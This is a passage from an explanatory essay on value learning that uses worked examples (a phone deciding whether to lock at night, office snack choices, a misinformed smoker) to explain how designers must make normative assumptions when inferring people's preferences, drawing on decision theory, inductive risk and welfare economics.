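| Lock the phone | −h | +b |
| Leave it unlocked | 0 | 0 |

If q is the probability that C is correct, and B is the only alternative, the expected value of locking is

q · b − (1 − q) · h

This is greater than zero only if

q > h / (h + b)

Suppose the engineers think wrongly locking the phone is three times as bad as rightly locking it is good, so h = 3 and b = 1. The phone should then lock only if the probability of C is above 3/4. If they reverse the values, to h = 1 and b = 3, it should lock whenever the probability is above 1/4.

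Now suppose that two companies have the same evidence and agree that C has a probability of 0.6. For the company that uses the first pair of values, locking has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it leaves the phone alone. For the company that uses the second pair, the expected value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, so it locks the phone. The first company acts as though B were correct, even though it believes C is more likely. So the most probable interpretation is not always the right one to act on.

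Neither h nor b appears in Nora's record. It lists when she stopped watching and how late she worked, and those entries would be the same whether a wrongly locked phone would ruin her evening or barely annoy her.

An engineer might hope to measure h by charging for an override. If Nora pays £5 to unlock her phone after a hard day and B is correct, the engineer can reasonably conclude that the lock did her at least £5 worth of harm. If C is correct, the payment measures how strong her lapse was, and she has lost both sleep and £5. The engineer can't use the payment to measure the harm without first choosing an interpretation.

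Nora may also object to a company overruling her, even on nights when she would be better off asleep. To allow for this, the engineers could subtract a further cost d whenever the phone locks without her agreement. The phone should then lock only if

q > (h + d) / (h + b)

With h = 1, b = 3 and d = 1, the threshold rises from 1/4 to 1/2. With h = 3, b = 1 and d = 1, it rises to 1, so the phone should never lock without her agreement. If Nora set up the lock herself, d might be close to zero. Two engineers may agree about her sleep but disagree about d because they disagree about whether a company has the right to enforce it.

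The engineers also need a basis for the probability of 0.6. B and C make Nora's record equally probable, so the record can't change the odds the engineers start with.

Engineers who can't defend any probability could follow the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of making the worst possible loss as small as possible. They wouldn't need q, but they would still need h and b. If they count a missed benefit as a loss, they will leave the phone unlocked when h = 3 and b = 1, and lock it when the values are reversed. Jeffrey thought this rule too pessimistic for general use, though he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes sensible.

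### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem under the name of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner reasoned that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They should be much more confident before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

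Rudner's argument also applies to a system that settles on one interpretation. If the system accepts C and from then on treats Nora as someone who wants to stop at eleven, its designers have decided how much evidence was enough.

Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a monkey, and the evidence that it is safe may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, either the doctor or the vet may get the wrong advice. Jeffrey proposed that she give both the probability that it is safe, so that each can decide what risk to take.

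This is a good reason for value learners to output a probability for each interpretation rather than a single verdict. A phone could show Nora a reminder at eleven instead of locking. If a wrong reminder is about as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 1/2, so a probability of 0.6 for C is high enough for a reminder, but not for a lock if h = 3 and b = 1. A single verdict on C couldn't work for both features, just as a single verdict on the vaccine couldn't work for both the doctor and the vet.

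But Jeffrey's scientist can leave the decision to the doctor, whereas a phone that locks itself has no doctor to leave it to. Someone has to write a rule for turning the probability into an action, and the rule contains a judgement about the two errors even if nobody intended one. A rule that locks the phone when the probability of C exceeds t is the right rule only if

h / b = t / (1 − t)

A designer who locks the phone whenever C is more likely than not treats the harm and the benefit as equal. One who waits until the probability reaches 0.9 treats the harm as nine times the benefit. Other critics of Rudner have argued that the consequences of errors matter when scientists decide how to act, but not what to believe. That may excuse a scientist who only publishes her conclusions from weighing the harm of a mistake, but it doesn't excuse someone designing a system that acts on its conclusions.

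Rudner had expected a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, and so has again decided that the evidence was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. But he admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that this difficulty might be fatal to it. He noted in a footnote that even Rudolf Carnap, who treated such probabilities as a matter of logic, thought choosing the formula for calculating them was a practical decision. Designers make a similar decision in Nora's case when they choose the starting odds between B and C, and her record can't correct those odds.

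Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists should consider the harm their errors could do when they choose their methods, classify their data and interpret their results. If she is right, Jeffrey's proposal can't keep judgements about harm out of scientists' work, because scientists have to make many of these choices before they have a probability to report.

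The designers of Nora's phone would face the same problem. Suppose they ask her at breakfast about each of her 28 late nights after hard days. After seven she clearly regrets staying up, after another seven she clearly doesn't, and after the remaining fourteen she just says it was late. The designers will have 21 regretful mornings out of 28 if they count the unclear answers as regret, but only seven if they count them as contentment. The first count will make C look much more probable than the second would. A designer who worries more about wrongly locking the phone than about wrongly leaving it unlocked has a reason to hesitate to count an unclear answer as regret. If she does hesitate and also sets a high threshold for locking, she may allow for the same worry twice.

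Designers can reduce this problem by reporting the unclear answers separately and showing how each way of counting them affects the probability. Rudner similarly wrote that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about which value judgements they make and which others they could have made. But designers can't report every possible classification, and the phone still has to use one of them tonight.

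### The smoker who is wrong about smoking

So far, the engineers have struggled because they don't know what Nora wants. But designers could know exactly what a person wants and still have to choose what to do. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a man who values smoking because he falsely believes that it barely affects his health. If he knew the truth, he wouldn't smoke. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help him smoke, and leaves the question open.

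His paper includes a formula that shows where the difficulty lies. The value V(o) that a person places on an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better or worse he expects things to be with respect to x if o happens than if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker gives smoking a value of 2 for its own sake and serious illness a value of −20. He thinks smoking adds one percentage point to his risk of illness, so its total value to him is 2 − 0.01 × 20 = 1.8. If smoking really adds thirty percentage points, its total value under the same desires is 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.

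B and C attribute different wants to Nora, but in this example everyone agrees that the smoker likes smoking, fears illness and is mistaken about the risk. A system that serves his current desire will fetch his cigarettes, and one that serves the desire he would have if he knew the facts will refuse.

De Font-Reaulx gives another example, in which Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf because he falsely believes it contains tuna. Few people would object if a system put tuna in his basket instead. He would probably be grateful when he opened the can, and if the system had misjudged him, he would have lost only the price of the tuna. Refusing to fetch an adult's cigarettes interferes much more with how he lives, and he may go on believing that smoking is harmless. But stopping him could add several years to his life.

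In both cases, the system could begin by telling the man the truth, which would often be enough. But if the smoker hears the evidence and doesn't believe it, the designers still have to decide whether the system should fetch his cigarettes. They would have to decide this even if Dennett were wrong and every person's behaviour supported only one interpretation.

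## How welfare economists handle inconsistent choices

The smoker has a clear desire and a false belief. Economists have argued for about two decades about people who know the facts and still make conflicting choices on different occasions. Suppose Priya's office gives out free snacks on Thursday afternoons. She picks an apple when her manager takes orders a week ahead, but a Mars bar when he brings the trolley round on the day. If he wants to give her the snack that is better for her by her own standards, he has to decide which choice to go by.

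Inconsistent choices matter to economists because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose. Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, gives the example of a policy that leads a woman, Norma, to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. People might never agree on whether she is better off, so economists ask whether she would choose the salad. That question has a definite answer only if she would make the same choice whenever they asked.

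People often choose inconsistently. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks, such as apples and Mars bars, for delivery a week later. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the design. Workers chose either after lunch or late in the afternoon, and delivery was at one of the same two times. For any given delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Infante and colleagues point out that everyone knows what these snacks are like and that hunger comes and goes, so the time of ordering is hardly a good reason to want a different snack next week. But this doesn't show which snack is the right choice.

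The experiment also suggests that Priya might order an apple at two o'clock and a Mars bar at five, even if she orders calmly, a week in advance. Her calm and the week's notice are therefore weaker reasons for a manager to trust her order.

Economists have a simple model of someone who changes her mind as the moment approaches, in which anything that will happen later counts for only a fraction β of its value. Suppose Priya would get 5 units of pleasure from the Mars bar, or 2 from the apple plus 4 units of better health later (the numbers are invented). If β is ½, her choices are as follows.

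| | Apple | Mars bar |
|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | ½ × (2 + 4) = 3 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
| On the day | 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 | 5 |

Many economists who use this model treat β as a fault and judge Priya's welfare without it. On that view, the apple is better for her, by 6 to 5, and choosing the Mars bar was a lapse. But suppose that the better health is worth only 2 units to Priya, and that she counts it double when she plans ahead because she likes to think of herself as a healthy eater. She would make the same two choices, but the Mars bar would now be better for her, by 5 to 4, and ordering the apple would be the mistake. These two accounts are related in the same way as B and C in Nora's case.

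### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to do without any account of what a person really wants. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is a feature of the situation that may affect what she picks but that someone choosing on her behalf would ignore, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. C(X, d) contains whatever she is willing to pick in that situation, and G is the set of situations that the economist accepts as a guide to her welfare. Then x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if she never picks y when x is available:

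x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

If Priya would take an apple over a stale biscuit at any hour, the apple is unambiguously better than the biscuit. But she sometimes picks the apple over the Mars bar and sometimes the reverse, so the rule doesn't rank those two.

Whatever a person chooses, the rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose the apple beat a bun, the bun beat the Mars bar and the Mars bar beat the apple. If the trolley held only these three, Priya would have to be willing to take one of them. But she never picks a snack when one that beats it is there, so she could take none of them, which is a contradiction. The rule also never overrules her, because nothing she picks in a situation in G can be unambiguously worse than something else she could have had. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rules that never overrule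 a person, none ranks more pairs of options.

A partial ranking can still be useful. In a later revision of the framework, Bernheim imagines someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the offer is presented. An economist can say that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without settling on an exact value.

But the gaps can be very large. Suppose that someone's β is 0.95 a day, a much milder inconsistency than Priya's, and that G includes every possible way of spreading a decision over several days. By a theorem in Bernheim and Rangel's paper, one of two treats arriving in k days is unambiguously better only if it is more than 1/0.95^(k−1) times as good as the other. That means at least 36 per cent better for treats a week away, and more than four times as good for treats thirty days away. A smaller advantage isn't enough because the person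 might settle for the worse treat, foreseeing that if they held out for the better one, they would trade it away for something sooner. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with numbers like these, the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

One could remove the conflict by treating "a Mars bar that Priya picks on the day" and "a Mars bar that Priya picks a week ahead" as different things, which would make her choices consistent. But if the manager chooses for her, she gets a third thing, a Mars bar that the manager picks, so he can't learn anything from her own choices about what to pick.

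He could also ask her which of her choices he should respect. Bernheim and Rangel reply that she would have to answer before the trolley arrived, just as she had ordered the apple before it arrived, so her answer couldn't settle whether she chooses better in advance. If he then asked which of her answers to respect, he would have no obvious place to stop.

To rank the two snacks, an economist therefore has to remove some of Priya's choices from G. Bernheim and Rangel would remove those in which a person misunderstood her options. In their example, a man chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when he has to read part of the description. Anyone who learned that the room was too dark to read in easily would go by the choice he made after hearing the description. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic,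 and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. For Bernheim and Rangel, a choice is a mistake if someone makes it in suspect conditions like these and her choices in better conditions contradict it.

If research showed that hungry people misjudge how they will feel after eating an apple, the manager would have reason to disregard Priya's choices at the trolley. The apple would then be unambiguously better, provided she always ordered apples in advance. But she may know exactly what both snacks are like. Some people would then say that her advance order is the better guide because she isn't tempted when she makes it. Others would say that only someone about to eat the Mars bar appreciates it properly. Bernheim and Rangel mention both arguments and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

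In later work, Bernheim explains why evidence settles only some of these cases. He imagines Norma choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers apples to pears, but she takes the yellow box because she remembers it as full of bananas, her favourite. Her judgement about the boxes is indirect, since she wants them only for what they contain, and opening the yellow one would prove her wrong. Her preference for apples over pears is a direct judgement about something she cares about for its own sake. Bernheim argues that behavioural research has found faults only in indirect judgements, and that an analyst who rejects a direct one merely disagrees with the person about what makes a good life. The smoker's judgement about cigarettes was indirect, but Priya's may be direct on both occasions.

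### Looking for what a person would choose without errors

Other economists try to work out what someone would choose if she made no errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their book *Nudge*, which begins with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off as the customers themselves would judge it. They define this by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

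Infante and colleagues describe a version by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker that closely resembles value learning. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits his answers to a model in which people distort probabilities and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. She then sets both effects to zero and uses the preferences that remain. In the terms of value learning, the model is the planner and the remaining preferences are the reward function. By using this planner, the doctor assumes that the patient's extra dislike of losses is a fault. If he really does mind losing a year of health more than he would enjoy gaining one, she leaves out part of what he wants.

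Infante and colleagues object that purification makes sense only if there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. To test this, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They ask whether his choice would still depend on the display if he had the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi.

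Infante and colleagues think Joe could be free of error and still choose inconsistently. He would know exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he would still have to decide how much weight to give each. If reasoning can't settle that, he has to pick somehow. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. Infante and colleagues accept that other choices are plain mistakes, as when confusing tariffs lead a household to pay one supplier more than another would charge for the same energy. Energy suppliers can be ranked by price whatever their customers think, but there is no such independent standard for ranking cake and fruit.

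Hausman replied that we can work out what Joe prefers without assuming there is an agent inside him. If Joe cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, those facts are enough to show that he would rather have the fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding to Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can follow his resolutions too rigidly. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have felt just as much regret if he had reached the till and found he had only enough money for fruit. Asking him which mood represents his true self doesn't help, since his answer may depend on his mood at the time.

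This is a good reason not to rely on regrets that someone expresses in only one setting. It doesn't show that people in general lack stable underlying preferences, because Infante and colleagues invented a Joe whose regrets balance, much as Dennett invented an Ella whose interpreters were equally successful. A real Joe might regret the cake in every setting and never regret the fruit. Researchers could find out how common each kind of person is.

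A later defence of purification doesn't rely on the idea of correct reasoning. It counts a person as rational if her attitudes fit together, however she formed them. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires him to take the fruit, believes the choice is up to him, and intends to take the cake. Changing the last intention would make him coherent, and we don't need to assume that a hidden Joe wanted the fruit all along.

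Joe would be just as coherent, though, if he gave up his intention to stay healthy and ate the cake, which is also a single change. Defenders of this view can break the tie by appealing to general knowledge about people, such as that health is usually good for them, because they treat preferences as evidence of what is good for someone rather than as what makes it good. But this knowledge is about people in general, not Joe in particular, and someone who thought it equally obvious that small pleasures make life better could break the tie the other way. Choosing between these general claims requires a normative assumption that Joe's own attitudes don't supply.

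### When neither choice is a mistake

The philosopher Johanna Thoma has suggested that a person's desires, and how much each matters to her, may not be precise enough to determine a single ranking of her options. If so, there may be no single ranking to recover from her inconsistent choices, and those choices may all be permissible.

In Priya's case, let w be the weight she gives to each unit of later health. The apple is worth 2 + 4w to her and the Mars bar 5, so the apple is better if w is greater than ¾. If w has no value more definite than "somewhere between ½ and 1", she can reasonably pick either snack. If the range were 0.8 to 1, she would still have no exact weight, but the Mars bar would be a mistake.

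Bernheim similarly came to think it likely that people have no overall ranking in their heads, and that they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question about their lives. The weights may vary with what they are paying attention to. He regards "true preferences" as a fiction that may be useful in models.

Brown and Jones each attributed a definite set of wants to Ella. Someone who accepts Thoma's suggestion can attribute to Priya a single, indefinite set that accounts for both of her choices, and so doesn't have to prefer one interpretation of her to another. The manager still has to choose a snack to put on her desk, but he wouldn't be choosing what she wants.

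### Values that economists rely on

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025) argue that economists must rely on values to infer welfare from inconsistent choices, and that they should state those values. Lecouteux had earlier co-written the critique of purification.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev begin with the features of a choice that influence a person. Some of these affect how good the options are for her, and the rest make up the context. In their example, a voter backs a politician called Smith partly because Smith's supporters have made him more visible on social media. The voter doesn't know this, and visibility is no reason to vote for anyone. But Lecouteux and Mitrouchev stress that the theorist draws the line between relevant features and context, and that the voter might draw it elsewhere.

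Write C_γ for what a person chooses in context γ, and ≻_γ for what is better for her in that context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define three values:

- Normative individualism: x can be better for her than y only if she would choose x over y in at least one context, and if she would choose x in every context, then x is better.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for her is the same in every context, so ≻_γ = ≻_γ′ for all γ and γ′.
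- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses is better for her in the context where she chooses it, so ≻_γ = C_γ for every γ.

If a person's choices never vary with the context, individualism implies both consumer sovereignty and context-independence, which is why economists could overlook the differences between the three for so long. But Priya ordered an apple and then chose a Mars bar when the trolley came. Consumer sovereignty implies that each snack was better for her when she chose it. Context-independence implies that one snack was better for her all along, so she made a mistake on one of the two occasions. The two values conflict in Priya's case, and individualism is compatible with either verdict.

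Besides Bernheim and Rangel's rule and purification, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev examine three other approaches. Robert Sugden would stop trying to work out what is best for Priya and make sure she is free to have what she wants when she wants it. He holds her responsible for all her choices, including those she later regrets. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that this leaves him with nothing to say about addicts who want to stop, or about supermarkets that scent the air to change their customers' moods. Daniel Kahneman proposed adding up a person's pleasure and pain from moment to moment, regardless of what she chooses or whether she says she is happier. He later gave more weight to how people remember their lives.

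Glenn Harrison and Don Ross start from Dennett and call their method the quantitative intentional stance. They give people simple choices between risks in a laboratory, where there should be fewer distractions, and look for the preferences that most probably lie behind the answers. They then use those preferences to judge whether, say, an insurance policy would be good for the same people, and treat choices that depart from them as noise. They acknowledge that the economist supplies a starting assumption about welfare, and answer the charge of paternalism by treating the economist as a consultant whose client has asked for help. But if the client is a bank employee who advises customers, whether the customers agree is a separate question. The method also works only for people whose preferences are fairly orderly, which may exclude Priya.

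| Approach | Individualism | Context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Yes | For the choices that remain | For the choices that remain |
| Purification | Intended, but doubtful | Yes | No |
| Quantitative intentional stance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sugden's freedom to choose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kahneman's sum of pleasure and pain | Doubtful | No | No |

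Lecouteux and Mitrouchev keep individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker value that they call consumer autonomy. Economists may take a person's choice as showing what is better for her only if she knows every way the context is influencing it and accepts that influence. If Priya can feel that hunger is pushing her towards the Mars bar, wishes that it weren't and gives in anyway, her choice isn't autonomous. Her manager could tell her what Read and van Leeuwen found and let her think again. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would rather help people compare their own views from different contexts in this way than guess what they would choose without errors.

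This respects Priya more than purification does, but somebody still has to decide what counts as context, and a person who thinks hunger is a good reason to eat a Mars bar won't count it. Priya may also accept the influence of hunger at five o'clock and reject it at two, just as Joe felt differently in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror.

### From the snack trolley to value learning

These economists agree on what people picked, and that research can expose many mistakes, such as looking the wrong way in traffic. Research can also show how a person's choices change with the time of day or the display, and a designer who knew all this about Priya would know a great deal about what she wants. The economists disagree about whether her hunger should count, and no one has proposed an experiment that would settle this for a person who understands both snacks. But Infante and colleagues claim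 only that there is no general reason to expect stable preferences beneath inconsistent choices. Some people may have them, and a designer who found good evidence of them in Priya would be discovering what she wants.

Designers face a further problem that the economists mostly set aside, which is that even consistent choices may not show what a person wants. Suppose that Priya picked the Mars bar at every hour and in every setting. The Mars bar would then be better for her by both Bernheim and Rangel's rule and normative individualism. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to her, and she might long for the apple and never be able to bring herself to take it. Economists exclude this possibility by assuming that a choice someone makes in every context shows what is better for her.

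Economists also tend to know what the options were. Read and van Leeuwen, for example, gave their workers a menu. But a designer who sees only that Ruth stayed at home on a Tuesday evening can't tell whether she decided against the class or forgot what day it was. To apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule to her, the designer would first have to infer which options she had in mind.

The rule also depends on seeing people choose under different conditions, and a system that controls the conditions may never vary them. Suppose the cafeteria always put the cake at the front and recorded what Joe took. Designers who relied on that record would conclude that cake was unambiguously better for him, because they had never seen him choose with the fruit in front.

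## Attempts to take the choice out of the designers' hands

Designers who don't want to decide what Nora really wants could look for a procedure that decides for them. They could keep several interpretations of her and act only where these agree, ask her how she wants to be interpreted, or look for her wants in her brain. They could also give up the idea that she has one true set of wants.

### Acting only where interpretations agree

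A cautious phone company might keep both interpretation B, that Nora wants to watch late after hard days, and interpretation C, that she wants to stop at eleven but loses her self-control. It would then do only what is good for her under both, so it would no longer have to decide which is correct. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which never overrules a person's choices, is cautious in a similar way.

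Suppose the company is considering three features for the evening after a hard day. The phone could lock at eleven, remind Nora of the time, or save her place in the video so she can carry on tomorrow. The table gives invented values for each feature, compared with doing nothing.

| | B | C | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the phone | −3 | +1 | +3 |
| Remind her | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Save her place | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

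Saving Nora's place is better than doing nothing on both B and C, so the company can add that feature without choosing between them. But if the company also keeps a reversed version of B, on which Nora wants the opposite of what B says she wants, then no option is better than another on all three.

The same thing happens with any reward function R. If R(x) > R(y), then −R(x) < −R(y), so R and its reverse can never both rank x above y. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every person has reversed interpretations that fit her behaviour perfectly. A system that waited for all the fitting interpretations to agree would therefore never rank one action above another.

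So designers have to remove some interpretations before they look for agreement. To exclude B reversed, they can make the normative assumption that people seldom do the opposite of what they want. Their choice of the remaining interpretations also matters, because adding an interpretation can destroy an agreement but never create one. An engineer who disliked a feature could block it by adding one more interpretation that counted against it.

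B and C still disagree about the lock, so under this rule the phone keeps the setting it was sold with, whether on or off. Whoever chose the factory setting has therefore made the decision in the case that worried the engineers most.

### Weighting interpretations by probability

The company could instead give each interpretation a probability and choose the feature with the highest expected value. This copes much better with reversed interpretations. If the system gives R a probability of w and −R a probability of 1 − w, the expected value of x is

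w · R(x) + (1 − w) · (−R(x)) = (2w − 1) · R(x)

At w = ½, every action is worth zero. At any higher w, the system ranks actions exactly as R does. Designers can therefore allow that Nora might always do the opposite of what she wants, as long as they think this less likely than the alternative.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, though. Bayes's rule gives the effect of new data on the odds between two interpretations:

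P(C | data) / P(B | data) = [P(C) / P(B)] × [P(data | C) / P(data | B)]

B and C predict the same behaviour, so the last fraction is always 1 and the odds between them stay where they started. Data can still lead the system to abandon A within weeks. Once the system has Nora's calendar and has fitted an error rate to each interpretation, B makes her 100 evenings about 2⁵⁹ times more probable than A does, since A treats all her late nights as noise.

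Weighting the interpretations also requires a common unit for their rewards. If the designers multiply all the rewards in one interpretation by three and divide its rationality parameter β by three, its predictions stay the same, so Nora's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either scale. But the choice of scale can change what the system does. When C had a probability of 0.6 and a wrong lock was three times as bad as a right one was good, locking the phone had an expected value of −0.6. With C's rewards tripled, the expected value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, so the system locks the phone.

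Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem with Mindermann, has argued that uncertainty can be useful to designers. *All I know is Goodhart* discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop serving its purpose once someone tries to maximise it. Dolphin trainers who give a fish for each piece of rubbish, for example, may teach their dolphins to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Armstrong thinks designers can reduce this effect by using everything they know about their uncertainty. A system that gives some weight to C will be slower to fill Nora's evenings with videos, even if it gives more to B. But it can only allow for interpretations that somebody has included, so if its designers never thought of C, it will simply maximise viewing.

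### Asking the person how to interpret her

Nora might say that she wants to be someone who goes to bed on time, or that nobody should take what she does at midnight seriously. These are meta-preferences, meaning preferences about her own preferences or about how others should interpret them.

Armstrong included meta-preferences in his 2019 plan for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function, a reward function that covers everything she cares about. As summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI system does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the assumptions, the definitions, the learning method and the process for combining the results.

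Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", in which a person compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. He would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long description might change her mind. The system weights each partial preference by how strongly she holds it, extends it to situations she hasn't considered, and adds up the results. Her meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights.

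Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a hard day Nora's wish to watch has a weight of 5 and her wish to sleep a weight of 4. If her wish to be someone who goes to bed on time adds 2 to the weight of sleep, sleep outweighs watching by 6 to 5. If it adds only ½, watching still outweighs sleep. Armstrong doesn't think a meta-preference should always prevail, since a vague wish to live up to some standard need not override a strong love for a particular person. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he is also very reluctant to discard a preference completely, because a weak preference seldom affects a decision and because he thinks most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple.

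On this plan, the designers don't have to decide whether Nora's late nights are lapses, but they do have to decide how to measure the weights, which preferences to group together and how much a meta-preference can change. Armstrong says that his method constructs a utility function instead of discovering one, and that it involves some arbitrary choices. He hopes these won't matter much, provided the result avoids disasters. He also warns that designers should either let the person's own views alter the procedure or recognise that they are overriding her.

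*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of attempts to align AI with human preferences, gives a reason to doubt that the weights should always add up. Some of a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Nora may have no rate at which she would trade a night's rest for an evening that feels like her own, in which case a system that scores them at 6 and 5 has invented one. Armstrong wants a single utility function because he expects it to stay stable if an AI modifies itself and to be easy to transfer between systems. These are good engineering reasons, but they aren't evidence that Nora has a single utility function.

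### A study of people reflecting

Armstrong's questions rely on people being able to say what they prefer without much help. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, draw on psychological research suggesting that people often don't form preferences about a new situation until they think about it. They built a system that discusses a value with someone and then uses a language model to judge new cases as that person would.

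In their main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue agent collect apples on a small grid, where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. They had to say whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully. Each person's session had five steps:

1. The system showed the participant a few varied examples, and she explained her verdict on each.
2. A language model guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others that she might consider.
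3. She explained whether those features mattered to her, and could go back once to revise her verdicts.
4. The system chose a new example that it was very unsure about and asked for her verdict.
5. She labelled 50 further examples, and the researchers checked the system's predictions against 20 of her labels.

The system scored 68 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. A version that was given her verdicts and explanations but not the reflective conversation scored 59. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should harm when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The two versions scored 65 and 53 per cent, though with so few people the size of the difference is very uncertain.

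Participants meant quite different things by "respectful". One considered only whether the blue agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others considered seven features each. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. If designers had chosen one definition of respect, it would have misrepresented many of these participants, who could supply their own definitions instead.

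In the driving study, people agreed more, and a network trained on 30 labelled examples from one person scored 79 per cent. The reflective system used only six examples, so it needed much less of each person's time. But where people can label enough cases, their labels may be a better guide than a conversation.

It is hard to tell how much the conversations revealed people's views and how much they changed them. Five participants in the main study reconsidered their definition of respect after seeing features the language model suggested. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well have been. But participants labelled the test examples only after the conversation, so a system that had changed someone's mind would get credit for predicting the new opinion. If some participants had also labelled examples beforehand, the researchers could have measured the change.

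### Which reflections count

If the phone company asks Nora whether to go by what she says at breakfast or at midnight, her answer may depend on when it asks, so the company faces the same regress as Priya's manager. A commenter on the post *A theory of human values* concluded that designers must eventually hand control to a framework or procedure for reflection that they specified in advance.

Whether this regress does any harm depends on how much Nora's answers differ. Let w be the weight that the system gives to what she says at breakfast, with the remaining 1 − w going to what she says at midnight. Suppose that when the company asks what w should be, she says 0.9 at breakfast and 0.3 at midnight. The system averages these answers using its current weights, which gives

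new w = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

It then repeats the calculation with the new w. The table shows what happens when one designer starts at 0.2 and another at 1.

| Rounds | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The designers began far apart, but after ten rounds their starting points no longer matter, because Nora's answers have determined the result. Each round multiplies the gap between the designers' weights by the difference between her two answers, which was 0.6 in the table. If she had said 1 at breakfast and 0 at midnight, the difference would have been 1, and each designer's w would have stayed where it started.

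The regress is therefore harmless for people who give some weight to what they want in other moods. Many people probably do, since someone who breaks a resolution at midnight will often admit that she had good reasons for making it. Designers could find out how common this is by asking people.

But Nora didn't choose the averaging rule. Suppose the designers had instead used only the answer from whichever mood had more weight. If w started at 0.2, the midnight answer would set it to 0.3, and midnight would still have more weight. If w started at 1, the breakfast answer would set it to 0.9, and breakfast would still have more weight. The same answers would then produce opposite results, depending on where the designers started.

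Armstrong avoids most such loops by ordering meta-preferences so that each applies only to those below it. Someone then has to choose the order of Nora's preferences. He acknowledges that preferences that refer to themselves remain a problem, such as a wish to give less weight to all simple meta-preferences, which is itself a simple meta-preference.

### Looking for wants in the brain

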